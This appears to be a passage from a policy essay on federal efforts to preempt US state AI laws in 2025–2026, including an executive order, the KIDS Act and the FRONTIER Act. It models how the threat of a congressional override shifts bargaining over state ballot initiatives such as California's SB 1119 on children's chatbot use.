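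President Trump then signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Under Section 8, the administration's proposals to Congress must not override lawful state rules on child safety. But the exception covers only those proposals, as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* pointed out. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over SB 1119. EPIC argues that a president can't cancel state laws, and it is right on that narrow point, since the order only directs officials to sue and withhold money.

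Pressure can still change a law without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled. The state was already rewriting the law before the suits, so they may have affected the timing more than the result.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", in a passage quoted by the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. By June it was offering a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass federal rules on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas of people, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). This resembles the soda tax deal, since supporters of one cause would get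 a law and the losses would fall partly on people with another. Children's advocates were uncomfortable with overriding the states, and the White House was divided over how far to go, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

The House passed the KIDS Act, its children's package, by 267 to 117 on June 29 (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). The package includes parts of a bill on chatbots. It overrides only state laws that conflict with it and leaves in place those that protect children more, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A Senate committee approved its own bills in August, including one on AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two houses still disagree over how much responsibility to place on companies.

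The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules for developers of the most powerful models. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing new duties on those developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill was aimed at. Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes that version more likely there. A Senate draft in September would instead have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

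### How an override changes the bargain

The chance of a federal override works much like the chance of losing a vote. In Gerber's example, the legislature can stop at 5 instead of 6 if there is a 50 percent chance that Congress will cancel whatever the state does, just as it could when the ballot measure had a 50 percent chance of failing to qualify or win.

A possible override discourages people from starting petitions, but makes a deal easier to reach once a petition has its signatures. In the bargaining example, the acceptable laws ran from 5.6 to 7.6. A 50 percent chance of an override halves the stakes but leaves the campaign just as expensive, so the range widens to between 4.6 and 8.6. An equal split is still 6.6.

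These discounts should be much smaller for rules on children's chatbots than for rules on the most powerful models. Both the KIDS Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state protections for minors in place, and the administration has instructed its own officials not to propose otherwise. A group considering an initiative on catastrophic risk, however, has to consider that Congress may preempt state law on that subject while its petition is circulating.

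A company may also value a state bargain as a draft of the federal one. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the industry's work on state laws "reverse federalism". Meanwhile, political groups funded partly by the company's president campaign for a national framework that would override the states. The two efforts are compatible if Congress adopts the terms that a company accepts in Sacramento. Those terms, including the proponent's concessions, could then outlast the state law.

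If Congress instead sets a minimum that states may exceed, someone will have to decide which state laws exceed it. California's SB 1119 limits children to two hours of chatbot use a day but requires companies to be audited only every two years. A federal law with yearly audits and no time limits would be stricter on audits but looser on children's use. A court that compared the laws provision by provision would keep California's time limits, but a court that compared them as a whole might have to decide whether yearly audits protect children better than a two-hour limit.
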